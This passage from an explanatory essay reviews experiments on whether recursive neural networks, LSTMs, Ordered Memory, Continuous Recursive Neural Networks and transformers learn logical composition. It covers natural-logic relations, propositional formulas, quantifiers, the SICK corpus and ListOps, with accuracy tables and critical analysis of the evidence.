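The first experiment tested whether a network can learn natural logic's rules for joining relations from examples. Bowman and colleagues invented a world of seven objects and 80 terms. Each term names a random set of those objects, so some sets have several names and others have none. Pairing every term with every term, in both orders, gives 6,400 statements, each labelled with one of the seven relations. They trained the network on half of the statements and tested it on the other half, after removing those that don't follow from the training statements, since even a perfect reasoner could only guess at them. That left 2,960 test statements.

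For each statement, the network gets only two vectors of 15 numbers, one for each term, which start out random. Terms have no parts, so there is no tree to merge. The two versions of the network differ only in the comparison layer, which multiplies the two vectors with each other in the tensor version but not in the plain one. The tensor version labelled 99.6% of the test statements correctly and the plain version 94.0%. Always answering "independence" would score 53.8%.

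One test statement that only the tensor version got right concerns terms 6 and 24. The training data relate both of them to term 28. Terms 6 and 28 are related by cover, and terms 28 and 24 are exact negations of each other. The answer follows in two steps:

- Term 24 names exactly the objects that term 28 leaves out. Terms 6 and 28 together include everything, so term 6 must include all the objects that term 28 leaves out. Everything in term 24 is therefore in term 6.
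- Cover also requires terms 6 and 28 to overlap. The objects they share are in term 6 but not in term 24, so term 6 is the larger set, and the relation is reverse entailment.

The same inference works with everyday words. *Animal* and *nonhuman* are related by cover, and *nonhuman* and *human* are exact negations, so *animal* includes everything human and more. The plain version predicted "independence", the most common label. Bowman and colleagues think the tensor version probably relied on the two statements about term 28, but 78 terms could have served as the middle link, so it may have used others.

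Many test statements can be inferred without a middle link. The 6,400 statements include each pair in both orders, so a random split leaves about half of the test statements with their reversed version in training. In the paper's small example, the training column lists term 4 as more general than term 8, and the test column lists term 8 as more specific than term 4. The network still has to learn that swapping the terms turns one kind of entailment into the other, but that is much easier than a join. If the plain version got all the reversed statements right, it missed about one in eight of the other test statements.

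The network also probably doesn't do anything like a proof. In a companion paper on single terms, Bowman and colleagues also scored the statements that don't follow from the training data, and the tensor version got 87.7% of those right. A system that relied only on proof would have to guess at them. More likely, training finds an arrangement of the 80 vectors that fits the thousands of known relations, and because it fits so many, it is often right about relations that can't be derived by joining known ones.

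The importance of the multiplication is less certain than the final scores suggest. In the companion paper, the plain version used slightly shorter vectors and scored only 84.8% on the provable statements, nearly ten points less than in 2015. In 2014, Bowman and colleagues thought better training was unlikely to fix this, but in 2015 they wrote that they couldn't rule it out.

The companion paper also repeats the test with real words from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. Bowman and colleagues used 36,772 pairs drawn from 3,217 nouns for organisms, with each pair labeled as more general, more specific, or "coordinate", meaning that both words come directly under the same heading. Trained on nine-tenths of the pairs, the tensor version reached 99.95% and the plain version 99.37%, excluding a few runs that failed to learn anything. With about a tenth as much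 training data, both fell to around 91%. Coordinate terms are only a loose stand-in for terms that exclude each other. *Pug* and *puppy* are coordinates in WordNet because both come directly under *dog*, but a pug can be a puppy.

### Formulas longer than any in training

A network that can relate single terms may still be unable to build the meaning of a phrase from its parts. In their second experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the terms with formulas of propositional logic. These formulas use *and*, *or* and *not* to combine six variables, *p1* to *p6*, each standing for a statement that can be true or false. The operators can apply to their own results, so formulas can be any length, and a test can use formulas longer than any in training.

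To label a pair of formulas, a computer goes through all 2⁶ = 64 ways of making the six variables true or false. Each formula is true in some of these assignments, and the seven relations apply to the two sets of assignments just as they apply to sets of objects.

Two variables are enough to show how this works. The string *not p1 and p2* has two readings, depending on whether *not* applies to the whole of *p1 and p2* or only to *p1*:

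| p1 | p2 | not (p1 and p2) | (not p1) and p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | false |

The two readings have different relations to the formula *p1*, which is true in the first two rows. *Not (p1 and p2)* is true in the last three rows. It overlaps with *p1* in the second row, and at least one of the two formulas is true in every row, so the relation is cover. *(Not p1) and p2* is true only in the third row. It never overlaps with *p1*, and neither formula is true in the last row, so the relation is alternation. Both readings have the same words in the same order, so the difference in label comes only from the grouping. The other four variables make no difference, so each row of the table stands for sixteen of the 64 assignments.

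Bowman and colleagues generated random pairs of formulas and discarded any pair containing a formula that is always true or always false, because the seven relations don't cover those. They also let each pair mention at most four of the six variables. Without this limit, most pairs would be about different variables, and "independence" would nearly always be the right answer. By a simple count, the limit also leaves under a million possible meanings in the data, which is still a lot for 25 or 45 numbers to encode. This is far fewer than the 2⁶⁴ meanings that 64 assignments allow, though Bowman and colleagues describe the task as demanding because the vectors must be able to distinguish that many.

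The training set had about 60,000 pairs with at most four operators in either formula. The test set had about 21,000, sorted by the number of operators in the longer formula, up to twelve. A poster by Bowman and colleagues gives the accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Operators in the longer formula | TreeRNTN | TreeRNN | Summing baseline | Always "independence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 100% | 91.3% | 55.6% |
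| 2 | 100% | 100% | 76.9% | 54.4% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 57.0% | 52.2% |
| 6 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 91.9% | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| 10 | 78.5% | 89.1% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| 12 | 75.7% | 84.8% | 42.0% | 50.5% |

Both tree models labelled more than 98% of unseen pairs correctly at the lengths they had trained on. Their accuracy declined on longer formulas, but those results are better evidence of composition. Bowman and colleagues held out pairs rather than individual formulas, so a short formula in a test pair may have appeared in other pairs during training. The network could then have treated it as a single term with known relations, as in the first experiment. It could not have treated a formula with five or more operators this way, because training included none that long. When the longer formula had twelve operators, three times the training limit, the TreeRNN still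 labelled 84.8% of pairs correctly, whereas always answering "independence" would have scored about half.

The summing baseline's results show how much the task depends on grouping. With one operator, the words alone determine what a formula means, because *p1*, *p2* and *and* can make only one statement. With two operators, a formula such as *not p1 and p2* is ambiguous without grouping, and the baseline's accuracy dropped by fourteen points. Even on its training data, it reached only 66.6%, against more than 99% for both tree models. Beyond five operators, it did worse than a network that always gave the same answer.

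The tree models made some errors, whereas a program that worked through truth tables would make none at any length. But their accuracy did not collapse at five operators, as it should have if they had only memorised the training pairs. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the networks learned an approximation to the logic that is accurate but loses something at each merge, so errors build up in larger trees. Similarly, in the hand-built example with *not not mobile*, the right answer became a little weaker after each *not*.

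It is more surprising that the TreeRNTN declined faster, since it can do everything the TreeRNN can and more. The two were nearly level with up to four operators, but the TreeRNN was ahead at every length from five onward. Bowman and colleagues suggest that the TreeRNTN used its extra capacity to learn many particular small trees directly, and so did not have to learn a general rule for combining parts. They mention two things that may have encouraged this. The TreeRNTN worked best with a weaker penalty on large weights, and they estimate that its composition function had about eight times as many weights as the TreeRNN's. The vector lengths give a ratio nearer four (roughly 16,900 weights against 4,100), though the TreeRNTN still had more.

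The explanation is plausible, though no experiment in the paper tests it. The 2014 version is a reason for caution about any comparison between the two networks. In that version, the TreeRNN reached just 90.5% on the shortest formulas, and at twelve operators it fell almost to the accuracy of always guessing the same relation. Bowman and colleagues also measured the distance between its vectors for formulas such as *a and (a and a)* and *a and (a and b)*. The vectors became nearly identical once the difference lay under several operators, while the TreeRNTN's stayed distinct. This looked like a clear defect of merging without multiplication, but a year later the same merging function, with better training, was the one that held up on long formulas.

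### Quantifiers with negation

The third experiment returned to the quantifiers of 2013 with cleaner data. The new language has twenty words: five nouns, four verbs, *not*, the quantifiers *some*, *all*, *most*, *two* and *three*, and their negations, such as *no* (the negation of *some*), *not-all* and *less-than-two*. Each of the 800 possible sentences consists of a quantifier, a noun and a verb, with an optional *not* before the noun, the verb or both.

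In 2013 the random split had held out pairs. This time Bowman and colleagues held out whole sentences, so no sentence in the 7,000 or so test pairs occurred anywhere in the 27,000 training pairs. The network couldn't treat a test sentence as a term with known relations and had to work from its words. For example, it might train on these two pairs:

- *most turtle swim* and *no turtle move*, which exclude each other
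- *all lizard reptile* and *some lizard animal*, where the first entails the second

A test pair might be *most turtle reptile* and *all turtle (not animal)*. The correct label is alternation, which means that the two sentences can't both be true but can both be false. To predict this label, the network must have learned that reptiles are animals, that *not animal* therefore excludes reptiles, and how *most* and *all* affect the relation between the sentences.

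The TreeRNTN labelled 99.7% of the test pairs correctly and the TreeRNN 99.2%. The few errors followed no consistent pattern and changed from run to run, which Bowman and colleagues take as a sign that nothing fundamental prevents a perfect score.

But the summing baseline, which ignores word order and grouping, reached 93.9%, compared with 35.4% for always answering "independence". It could do this well because the sentence frame is fixed. As in *all turtle swim*, the noun always fills the quantifier's first position and the verb its second, and no noun is also a verb, so the words alone identify their positions. The baseline can therefore learn that a sentence with *all* entails the same sentence with a more specific noun or a more general verb, without representing the sentence's structure.

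The sum leaves only the position of *not* unclear. *All (not turtle) swim* and *all turtle (not swim)* have the same sum, and 58.8% of the pairs contain a sentence with exactly one *not*. Even if the baseline got every other pair right, it must have been right on about 90% of these, so the words nearly determine the label even when the grouping could matter. Still, the baseline made about twenty times as many errors as the TreeRNTN. The experiment is good evidence that these networks can learn what quantifiers contribute to an inference, but much weaker evidence that they need the tree to do it.

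The data also leave out some inferences that would have been informative to test. In his doctoral dissertation, *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations*, Bowman (2016) explains that a program based on MacCartney and Manning's natural logic produced the labels. The program's conclusions are all valid, but it can't derive every valid conclusion, and he dropped the pairs it couldn't label. One such pair is *all pets growl* and *some pet (not growl)*, which are exact negations of each other. Relating them requires recognizing how a *not* inside the sentence turns one quantifier into the opposite of another. The network's near-perfect score therefore covers only inferences that natural logic can handle.

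There is a more important omission. In 2013 the hardest condition had kept two quantifiers apart throughout training, and the network then got every target pair wrong. The 2014 version repeated this condition with the new language, and the results were much better:

| Quantifier pair missing from training | TreeRNTN accuracy on that pair |
|---|---|
| *two* / *less-than-two* | 100% |
| *no* / *no* | 99.9% |
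| *not-all* / *not-most* | 93.8% |
| *all* / *some* | 78.4% |

Each quantifier still occurred with the nine others, so the network had plenty of indirect evidence, which it seems to have used. This counts against the pessimistic reading of the 2013 failures, that such networks mostly memorise patterns. The test sets were also better than those of 2013, where all the pairs in a target set had the same label. Still, *all* and *some* are among the most basic quantifiers, and the network got more than a fifth of the pairs wrong. Bowman and colleagues wrote at the time that the model might not generalise from such restricted data. They tried only four of the 55 possible pairs because training was slow, and the 2015 paper drops the condition. Its 99.7% comes from a split in which the network could train on every combination of quantifiers, so the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing.

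### English sentences from the SICK corpus

For the fourth experiment, Bowman and colleagues used SICK ("Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge"), a collection of about 10,000 English sentence pairs made for a research competition in 2014. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) describe in *SemEval-2014 Task 1* how they built it from captions of photographs and short videos. They simplified the captions and rewrote each one in up to three ways. For example, they turned *The turtle is following the fish* into a sentence with a similar meaning (*The turtle is following the red fish*), one that contradicts it (*The turtle isn't following the fish*), and one with mostly the same words but a different meaning (*The fish is following the turtle*). They then paired the sentences, added some unrelated pairs, and had ten people judge whether the first sentence in each pair entails the second,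 contradicts it or does neither, which the corpus calls "neutral". The majority judgment became the pair's label.

SICK has only about 4,500 training pairs, far too few for a network to learn English words from scratch. Bowman and colleagues therefore gave the network a good deal of help:

- Its word vectors came from GloVe, a method that derives vectors from the company words keep in a large body of text, here Wikipedia.
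- It trained on a further 600,000 pairs of caption phrases with rough labels that a computer had assigned.
- A parser, a program that works out a sentence's syntax, supplied the trees.
- Where the two sentences had an identical phrase, a single word replaced it in both.

The last of these does part of the network's work beforehand. When two sentences share most of their structure, it lines them up and removes what they have in common, so the network has to compose only what is left.

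The TreeRNTN labelled 76.9% of the test pairs correctly, the TreeRNN 74.9% and the summing baseline 73.4%. The TreeRNTN therefore led the summing baseline, which has no access to structure, by only 3.5 points. Always answering "neutral" would score 56.7%. The winning system in the competition had reached 84.6%, and the median was 77.1%. The TreeRNTN would have beaten eight of the eighteen entries, a respectable result for a network with no hand-written rules about word meanings.

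Bowman sorted some of the test pairs by how the two sentences differ. In the table, the share is each category's estimated frequency in the test set:

| Difference between the sentences | Share | Always "neutral" | Summing baseline | TreeRNN | TreeRNTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active and passive | 4% | 0% | 76% | 68% | 88% |
| Only a negation | 7% | 0% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One word or phrase replaced | 24% | 28% | 72% | 64% | 72% |
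| Several edits | 39% | 68% | 61% | 66% | 64% |
| Few or no content words in common | 26% | 96% | 68% | 79% | 96% |

Bowman cites the passive and negation scores as signs that the TreeRNTN had learned to encode the relevant structures, but the scores are weak evidence. He sorted pairs until each category had at least 25. If these two categories had exactly 25 each, the TreeRNTN led by three pairs on the passive and one on negation.

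The passive pairs also don't test whether a network distinguishes who acts from who is acted on. A typical entailment pair is *The patient is being helped by the doctor* and *The doctor is helping the patient*. None of the pairs in this category was neutral, as the zero for constant guessing shows, so a network could do well by answering "entailment" whenever the words match. A proper test would need pairs in which one sentence keeps the words but reverses the roles, such as *The patient is helping the doctor*. SICK contains such sentences, but the breakdown has no category for them.

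The TreeRNTN did exactly as well as the summing baseline on replaced words, the category closest to the earlier experiments with artificial data. On pairs with several edits, the largest category, it did slightly worse than always guessing the same label. Most of its advantage in the table comes from pairs of sentences with almost nothing in common, such as *Dough is being spread by a man* and *A woman is slicing meat with a knife*. Nearly all of these pairs are neutral, and a model needs little grasp of structure to recognise that. The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Weighted by frequency, the category scores would put the summing baseline at about 68.5%, but it achieved 73.4%.

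The competition results confirm that a system can do well on SICK with very little structure. *Illinois-LH* (Lai and Hockenmaier, 2014) describes the winning system, which combines many hand-designed measures of how similar two sentences are. Lai and Hockenmaier also tested some of these measures alone. A check for *not*, *no* or *nobody* in either sentence found 86.4% of the contradictions in a trial set. Word overlap, together with a list of words that exclude each other, such as *sit* and *stand*, identified 82.6% of the entailments and 83.6% of the neutral pairs. Marelli and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call this approach "very brittle" because it depends on how they happened to build the corpus. For instance, they had rarely combined negation with a rearrangement of the words, so *not* nearly always signalled a contradiction. A system that used no composition came third with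 83.1%, while systems that relied on composition alone scored around 70%.

Some of SICK's labels are also uncertain. *MonaLog* (2019) reports that when researchers rechecked 3,016 of the pairs, they changed the label of 409. Those pairs weren't a random sample, but *MonaLog* estimates that more than one pair in ten may be doubtful. Sometimes it is unclear whether the two sentences describe the same thing. SICK's annotators did not think that *A woman is wearing an Egyptian headdress* contradicts *A woman is wearing an Indian headdress*, since there could be two women. Such judgements depend on what a reader imagines, and a network that composed every sentence correctly would still have to guess at them. A difference of a few points on this corpus is therefore weak evidence about whether a network has learned to compose.

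### Can recursive networks learn logical semantics?

The networks in the 2015 paper were given the tree for every formula and sentence, so they only had to learn the equivalent of Montague's *g*. The paper's title is bolder than its text, because "logical semantics" might suggest that the networks learned the syntax too. Learning *g* is still a real part of explaining how sentences get their meanings, and the formula experiment is good evidence that a network can learn a fair approximation to *g* from examples.

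The labels in the first three experiments also came from a logic. They are therefore always correct, but the networks learned only to imitate an existing system, in invented languages with at most 80 terms. In his dissertation, Bowman writes that he does not claim the models are effective at logical inference "in any more general sense". He also narrows the 2015 paper's description of the formula task, from reproducing the behaviour of a theorem prover to identifying valid theorems "over this small domain".

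Bowman and colleagues also noted that they had not tried sentences with several quantifiers or with relative clauses, where meaning depends much more on structure than it does in *all turtle swim*. They found any test of this kind difficult to design, because training data that are too sparse give the network no fair chance to learn the logic, while data that are too rich reveal the answers. Logical theory offers little guidance on the right balance. The choice has a large effect, since the same kind of network scores 78.4% or 99.7% depending on which of the two quantifier splits is used. The evidence is also limited to the networks' answers. Bowman could not say whether entailment corresponds to anything recognisable in the geometry of the vectors, or how the vector for *all* acts on the vector for *turtle*, and no method in 2016 came close to showing this.

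Bowman and colleagues also had substantial reasons for optimism. Training rewards a network only for labelling the training examples correctly, not for finding general rules. With enough data, the networks still found rules, or something that worked much like them, in each of the artificial languages. The researchers found "no fundamental obstacles", and even wrote that there was not yet any clear level of complexity at which other methods succeed and neural networks fail. Their own results on formulas count against that last claim, because the TreeRNTN was wrong on a quarter of the pairs at twelve operators, where a truth table is never wrong. But the decline in accuracy was gradual, and they had reason to hope that better training would reduce it, because it had already helped the TreeRNN so much.

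They attributed the weaker results on English mainly to a shortage of data, and wrote on their poster that 4,500 examples are not enough to learn how meanings combine in English. Bowman later helped create the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs of sentences written and labelled by people, and trained newer networks on it. Even with more data, the networks did not match the results from the artificial experiments. He picked out 28 test pairs that depend on a relation between two particular words, which the tensor network had learned almost perfectly in the first experiment, and the best of five networks got 71% of them right. In an invented world of 80 terms, each term appears in dozens of training statements, whereas most English words are rare, and a test will always contain pairs of words that never appear together in the training data.

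## The same logic task when the sentence tree is not given

In every experiment so far, the network received the tree along with the sentence and only had to learn how to merge the parts. A reader of English gets the words in sequence, without a tree. Several research groups have since repeated the formula task with networks that receive only a string of symbols. The task suits this purpose because, as the summing baseline showed, the words alone reveal so little about the answer.

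The researchers left the brackets in the string as ordinary symbols, because otherwise no network could tell which reading of *not p1 and p2* a label refers to. The network has to learn from examples what a bracket does, just as it learns what *not* does. This is harder than being given the tree, but easier than finding the grouping in English sentences, which don't mark it with brackets.

### An LSTM that reads the brackets

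Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015), in *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, asked why tree networks, which looked like the more principled choice for language, did little or no better on English than networks that read from left to right. One possible explanation was that the left-to-right networks learn to use the tree by themselves.

To test this, they compared three tree networks with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with a memory. The memory is a list of numbers, and the network updates each of them at every symbol:

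new memory = f × old memory + i × u

Here *u* is the proposed new content, *f* sets how much of the old memory to keep, and *i* sets how much of the new content to add. Both *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1. The network computes *u*, *f* and *i* from the current symbol and its own previous output. Its output after the last symbol is the vector for the whole formula.

In *(p1 (and (not (p2 (or p3)))))*, the innermost part is *p2 or p3*. A tree network starts there, but the LSTM reads *p1*, *and*, and *not* first and must keep them in memory until it has processed *p2 or p3*. Deeper formulas leave more unfinished pieces to store in the same fixed amount of memory.

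Bowman and colleagues again trained the networks on formulas up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. A sudden fall in accuracy just past the training limit would suggest that a network had memorised structures. After training on up to four operators (about 90,000 pairs), the LSTM's accuracy fell 10 points between four operators and five, while the next largest drop for any network was 4.4 points. After training on up to six operators (about 160,000 pairs), the LSTM lost only 3 points just past the limit, and it handled longer formulas better than the best tree network had after training on up to three.

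So the LSTM learned to use the brackets, but it needed more and longer examples. The tree networks were more accurate throughout. Even on its training data, the LSTM reached only 94.8%, while each tree network exceeded 98%. Bowman and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. As they added data, the LSTM's accuracy rose at about the same rate as the tree networks', so more data of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

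### Ordered Memory

The LSTM has one memory for everything, with no separate place for finished phrases. *Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network that also reads from left to right but stores completed phrases in separate slots, arranged as a stack. For the formula task, it had 24 slots of 200 numbers each.

At each symbol, the network has several candidate phrases that end at the previous symbol. One is the previous symbol alone, another is that symbol merged with the top phrase on the stack, and so on down the stack. The new symbol helps the network select the candidate that is now complete. The network puts that phrase on the stack in place of any phrases merged into it, then builds new candidates that end at the new symbol.

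Here are the steps for *(not p1) and p2*, without the brackets:

| Symbol read | Phrase now complete | Stack | New candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | none | empty | *not* |
| p1 | *not* | *not* | *p1*; *not p1* |
| and | *not p1* | *not p1* | *and*; *(not p1) and* |
| p2 | *and* | *not p1*, *and* | *p2*; *and p2*; *(not p1) (and p2)* |

The last candidate covers the whole string, and its vector stands for the formula. The selection at the third step determines the scope of *not*. If the network had selected *p1* alone when it read *and*, *not* would have stayed on the stack as a separate piece, and the final candidate would have been *not (p1 and p2)*. The brackets are the only clue to the right selection.

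The actual network gives every candidate a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and stores a mixture in those proportions, which makes the tree "soft". It uses weights because training relies on the effects of small changes to the network's numbers. A small change always shifts the mixture a little, but if the network picked a single candidate, the same change would usually leave the choice as it was and training would get no signal about how to improve it. In a well-trained network, nearly all the weight should end up on one candidate.

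Earlier networks with soft stacks had trouble because mixing blurred everything they had stored, and the blur built up from step to step. In Ordered Memory, the slots deeper than the selected phrase keep their contents. The network also has a new merging step, the gated recursive cell, which combines the left part, the right part and newly computed content. Three sets of learned gates control how much of each goes into the result, so the cell can pass one part on almost unchanged.

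When Shen and colleagues replaced the gated cell with the TreeRNN's simpler merging step, accuracy at seven operators fell from 98% to 69%. Yet the same simple step works very well when the network is given the tree. A network that has to find its own tree probably performs many useless merges, and gates can limit the damage.

### The Continuous Recursive Neural Network

The network in Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks* (2021) also builds a soft tree, but it processes the whole string at once rather than from left to right. In each round, it merges neighbouring elements wherever they are ready to be combined.

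Every position in the string has two numbers besides its vector. One records how far the position still exists, and it starts at 1. The other, which the network computes afresh in each round, is the probability that the position should now merge into its right-hand neighbour. Here are the rounds for *(not p1) and (not p2)*, again without the brackets, if all the probabilities are 0 or 1:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
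|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *not* | *p1* | *and* | *not* | *p2* |
| After round 1 | gone | *not p1* | *and* | gone | *not p2* |
| After round 2 | gone | *not p1* | gone | gone | *and (not p2)* |
| After round 3 | gone | gone | gone | gone | *(not p1) (and (not p2))* |

The four merges take three rounds because the two *not*s merge at the same time. In round 2, *and* skips over the empty fourth position to reach its nearest existing neighbour.

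In the trained network, the probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1. If *c* is the probability that the left-hand neighbour merges, the updates are

new vector = c × merged vector + (1 − c) × old vector

new existence of the neighbour = (1 − c) × its old existence

When *c* is 0.9, the position's new vector is 90% the merged vector and 10% the old one. The neighbour's existence drops from 1 to 0.1, so it has little effect in later rounds. A high probability at one position also lowers those of its neighbours. Otherwise, *and* might merge into *not* in the same round that *not* merges into *p2*, which would put the content of *and* in a position about to disappear. The network stops when only the last position still exists.

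The merging step uses almost the same gated cell as Ordered Memory. The main practical gain is speed. Training on 50 strings of 701 to 1,000 symbols took about one minute, compared with 35 minutes for Ordered Memory.

### Longer formulas and new patterns of negation

Shen and colleagues trained on formulas with up to six operators and tested on seven to twelve. They also made three harder splits, each of which removes a pattern of negation from the training data and tests on it:

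- Split A removes formulas in which *and* comes directly before *(not p1)*.
- Split B removes formulas in which *and* comes directly before any negated part, however long.
- Split C removes formulas in which either *and* or *or* does.

The training data in split C still includes plenty of negation, for example in *(not p1) and p2*, but never a negated part on the right-hand side of *and* or *or*. The split resembles the hardest condition of the 2013 quantifier experiment, where *most* and *no* both occurred in training but never together.

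| Network | 7 operators | 12 operators | Split A | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88% | 69% | 84% | 60% | 59% |
| Ordered Memory | 98% | 92% | 94% | 91% | 81% |
| Continuous Recursive Neural Network | 97.8% | 92.2% | 99% | 98% | 92% |
| TreeRNN with the true tree | 98% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 86% |
| Gated cell with the true tree | 98% | 92% | 95% | 95% | 90% |

The Continuous Recursive Neural Network's length scores come from a comparison in *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2024). The scores on the splits come from the 2021 paper, which gives nearly the same length scores (98% and 93%).

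The model in the last row uses Ordered Memory's merging step but is given the tree, so comparing it with the second row shows how much accuracy Ordered Memory loses by having to find the tree itself. It loses no measurable accuracy on longer formulas but up to nine points on the splits, which means that the grouping it learns is less reliable on unfamiliar patterns. The LSTM scores only about ten points above constant guessing on splits B and C. Its training data contained every symbol many times, and it handled negation well in other positions, but little of that carried over to these splits.

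The Continuous Recursive Neural Network beat even the networks given the true tree on all three splits. A learned tree can hardly be better than the right one, so the difference must come from something else, such as the details of the cell or training. The two papers tuned their networks separately.

Some of the lead over the LSTM also comes from the cell, which does the merging. In 2021, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea ran their cell strictly from left to right, with no learned tree, and it scored 80.9% at twelve operators, compared with 69% for the LSTM and 93.1% for their full network. About half the improvement therefore came with the better cell, and the other half with a learned merging order.

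### Transformers on the formula task

In 2015, Bowman and colleagues left out networks with attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on any symbol in the string. They saw no reason why it should help or hurt in keeping track of structure. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, appeared two years later and relies on attention throughout. It processes all positions in parallel. In each layer, every position takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors at the other positions and then transforms the result. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights.

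The first results were poor. Shen and colleagues reported about 51% for their transformer at nearly every length, and explained that it had learned only how common each label is. They suspected a problem intrinsic to attention and cited as similar an earlier experiment in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* (Tran, Bisazza and Monz, 2018). But the transformer in that experiment did learn the task. It did about as well as an LSTM after training on formulas of every length up to twelve operators. It fell behind only when trained on formulas of up to six, both on familiar lengths and, more clearly, on longer ones.

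The 51% therefore reflects a failure of training and is weak evidence about what transformers can learn. In 2024, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea used a newer method of encoding each symbol's position and got 90.7% at seven operators, slightly above the 2019 LSTM. At twelve operators their transformer got 52.3%, not much better than always giving the same answer, while the LSTM still got 69%. So transformers can learn the task, but what they learn seems more closely tied to the lengths seen in training than what the LSTM learns.

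Several modified transformers do better. Most build on the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer again and again, so that an operation the network has learned is available at every stage:

| Network | 7 operators | 12 operators |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2019 | 51% | 48% |
| Transformer, 2024 | 90.7% | 52.3% |
| Gated Universal Transformer | 96.4% | 52.0% |
| Neural Data Router | 93.6% | 73.9% |
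| Sparse Universal Transformer | 98% | 81% |

The Neural Data Router adds attention that favours the nearest matching symbol and a gate that can leave a position unchanged for as long as necessary. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea point out that these changes make it similar to their own recursive network, which merges each position with its nearest remaining neighbour and also has a gate. The main difference is that their network deletes what it has already used.

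*Sparse Universal Transformer* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces the model of that name. Its repeated layer contains many small sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each symbol, which limits the computation a large layer needs. The model also learns when to stop processing each position.

*Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2024) presents the Gated Universal Transformer, which repeats a layer and adds a gate and a learned stopping point. It was nearly perfect on problems with seven operators but no better than the ordinary transformer on those with twelve. Repeating a layer is evidently not enough for a model to learn a general method.

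### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

ListOps, a test that Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman published in 2018, shows the difficulty most clearly. Each problem is a nested list of operations on single digits, such as

MAX(1, 3, SUM(4, 5, MIN(9, 7)), 4)

The innermost operation is MIN(9, 7), which is 7. The network needs that 7 to compute SUM(4, 5, 7), which is 6 because ListOps keeps only the last digit of 16. It then needs that 6 to compute MAX(1, 3, 6, 4), which is also 6. Attention gives the position of *5* direct access to *MIN*, *9* and *7*, but this doesn't help until an earlier layer has computed the minimum.

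If each layer handles one level of nesting, this expression needs three layers and an expression with thirty levels needs thirty. A cleverer method might handle several levels per layer, but the number of layers is fixed, while nesting can grow indefinitely. Researchers have proved a version of this limit, showing that a standard transformer with limited numerical precision can compute only what fixed-depth circuits can. This limit applies to answers the network gives in a single pass. A language model that first writes out "MIN(9, 7) = 7" runs through its layers again for every symbol it writes, so these steps can make up for missing layers.

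This limit does not seem to explain the transformers' losses on long formulas. Each operator adds at most two merges, so the tree for a formula with twelve operators has at most 24 levels. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea ran the Neural Data Router with 30 layers, which should be enough even if each layer handles only one level. It scored 72.6% at twelve operators, slightly less than with the 15 layers used in training. Training on short formulas apparently produced a method that works less well on long ones, even when the network has more layers.

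The ListOps scores support the same conclusion. With a million training examples of up to six levels, the Neural Data Router reached 95.1% on expressions with eight to ten levels, against 63.2% for an ordinary transformer. On expressions of 900 to 1,000 symbols with up to twenty levels, it scored 18.2%, and the transformer scored 10.1%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The Continuous Recursive Neural Network, trained on expressions of at most 100 symbols, scored 99.4%.

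But no list in that network's training data had more than five items, and on test problems with fifteen items per list it scored only 46.1%, below the Neural Data Router's 55.6%. It had learned to handle problems deeper than its training examples but not much longer lists, even though both are new combinations of familiar parts.

### Whether right answers come from the right tree

High accuracy on long formulas suggests that a network has found the right grouping. Ordered Memory allows a more direct check, because one can read a tree off the candidates it weights most heavily. Shen and colleagues compared these trees with the true ones using an F1 score, which is 100 if the groupings match exactly and falls with each missing or wrong grouping.

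On ListOps the score was 100. On formulas it averaged 84.3 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4, so some runs found nearly the true trees and others found very different ones. Answer accuracy hardly varied between runs. It was 98% for formulas with seven operators and about 91% to 93% for those with twelve.

This happens because several trees can give the same meaning. *(p1 and p2) and p3* is true in exactly the same cases as *p1 and (p2 and p3)*, so a network that always used the second grouping would get every such formula right, however it was bracketed. Shen and colleagues examined some of the deviating trees and found that all of them were valid ways to compute the answer. Since the labels depend only on meaning, training doesn't favour the true tree over an equivalent one. The network only has to recover the groupings that affect the meaning, such as the scope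 of a *not*.

A network can therefore compose meanings correctly without recovering the syntax. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to discover a language's grammar by training a network to understand it, but not a serious one for Montague's equation, since the principle of compositionality allows more than one syntax for the same meanings.

*Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (Williams, Drozdov and Bowman, 2017) examined two earlier networks that learn their own trees while training on tasks with English sentences. Such networks had often beaten networks given trees from a parser, but only one of the two did so in the new tests. The learned trees changed from one training run to the next and tended to be shallower than those in the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences that linguists have analysed by hand. They also did not resemble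 the trees of any other theory of grammar that Williams and colleagues knew of.

The Continuous Recursive Neural Network produces similar trees. After training on MultiNLI, a large collection of English inference problems, it grouped one sentence from a film review like this:

((((i did) not) like) (((a single) minute) ((of this) (film .))))

A linguist would join *this* with *film* before adding *of*, and would normally add *I* last. The network joined *I* with *did*, and *of* with *this*. Nobody knows what meaning the network assigns to *of this*, so we can't say that these odd groupings are equivalent to the right ones, as we could with *and*.

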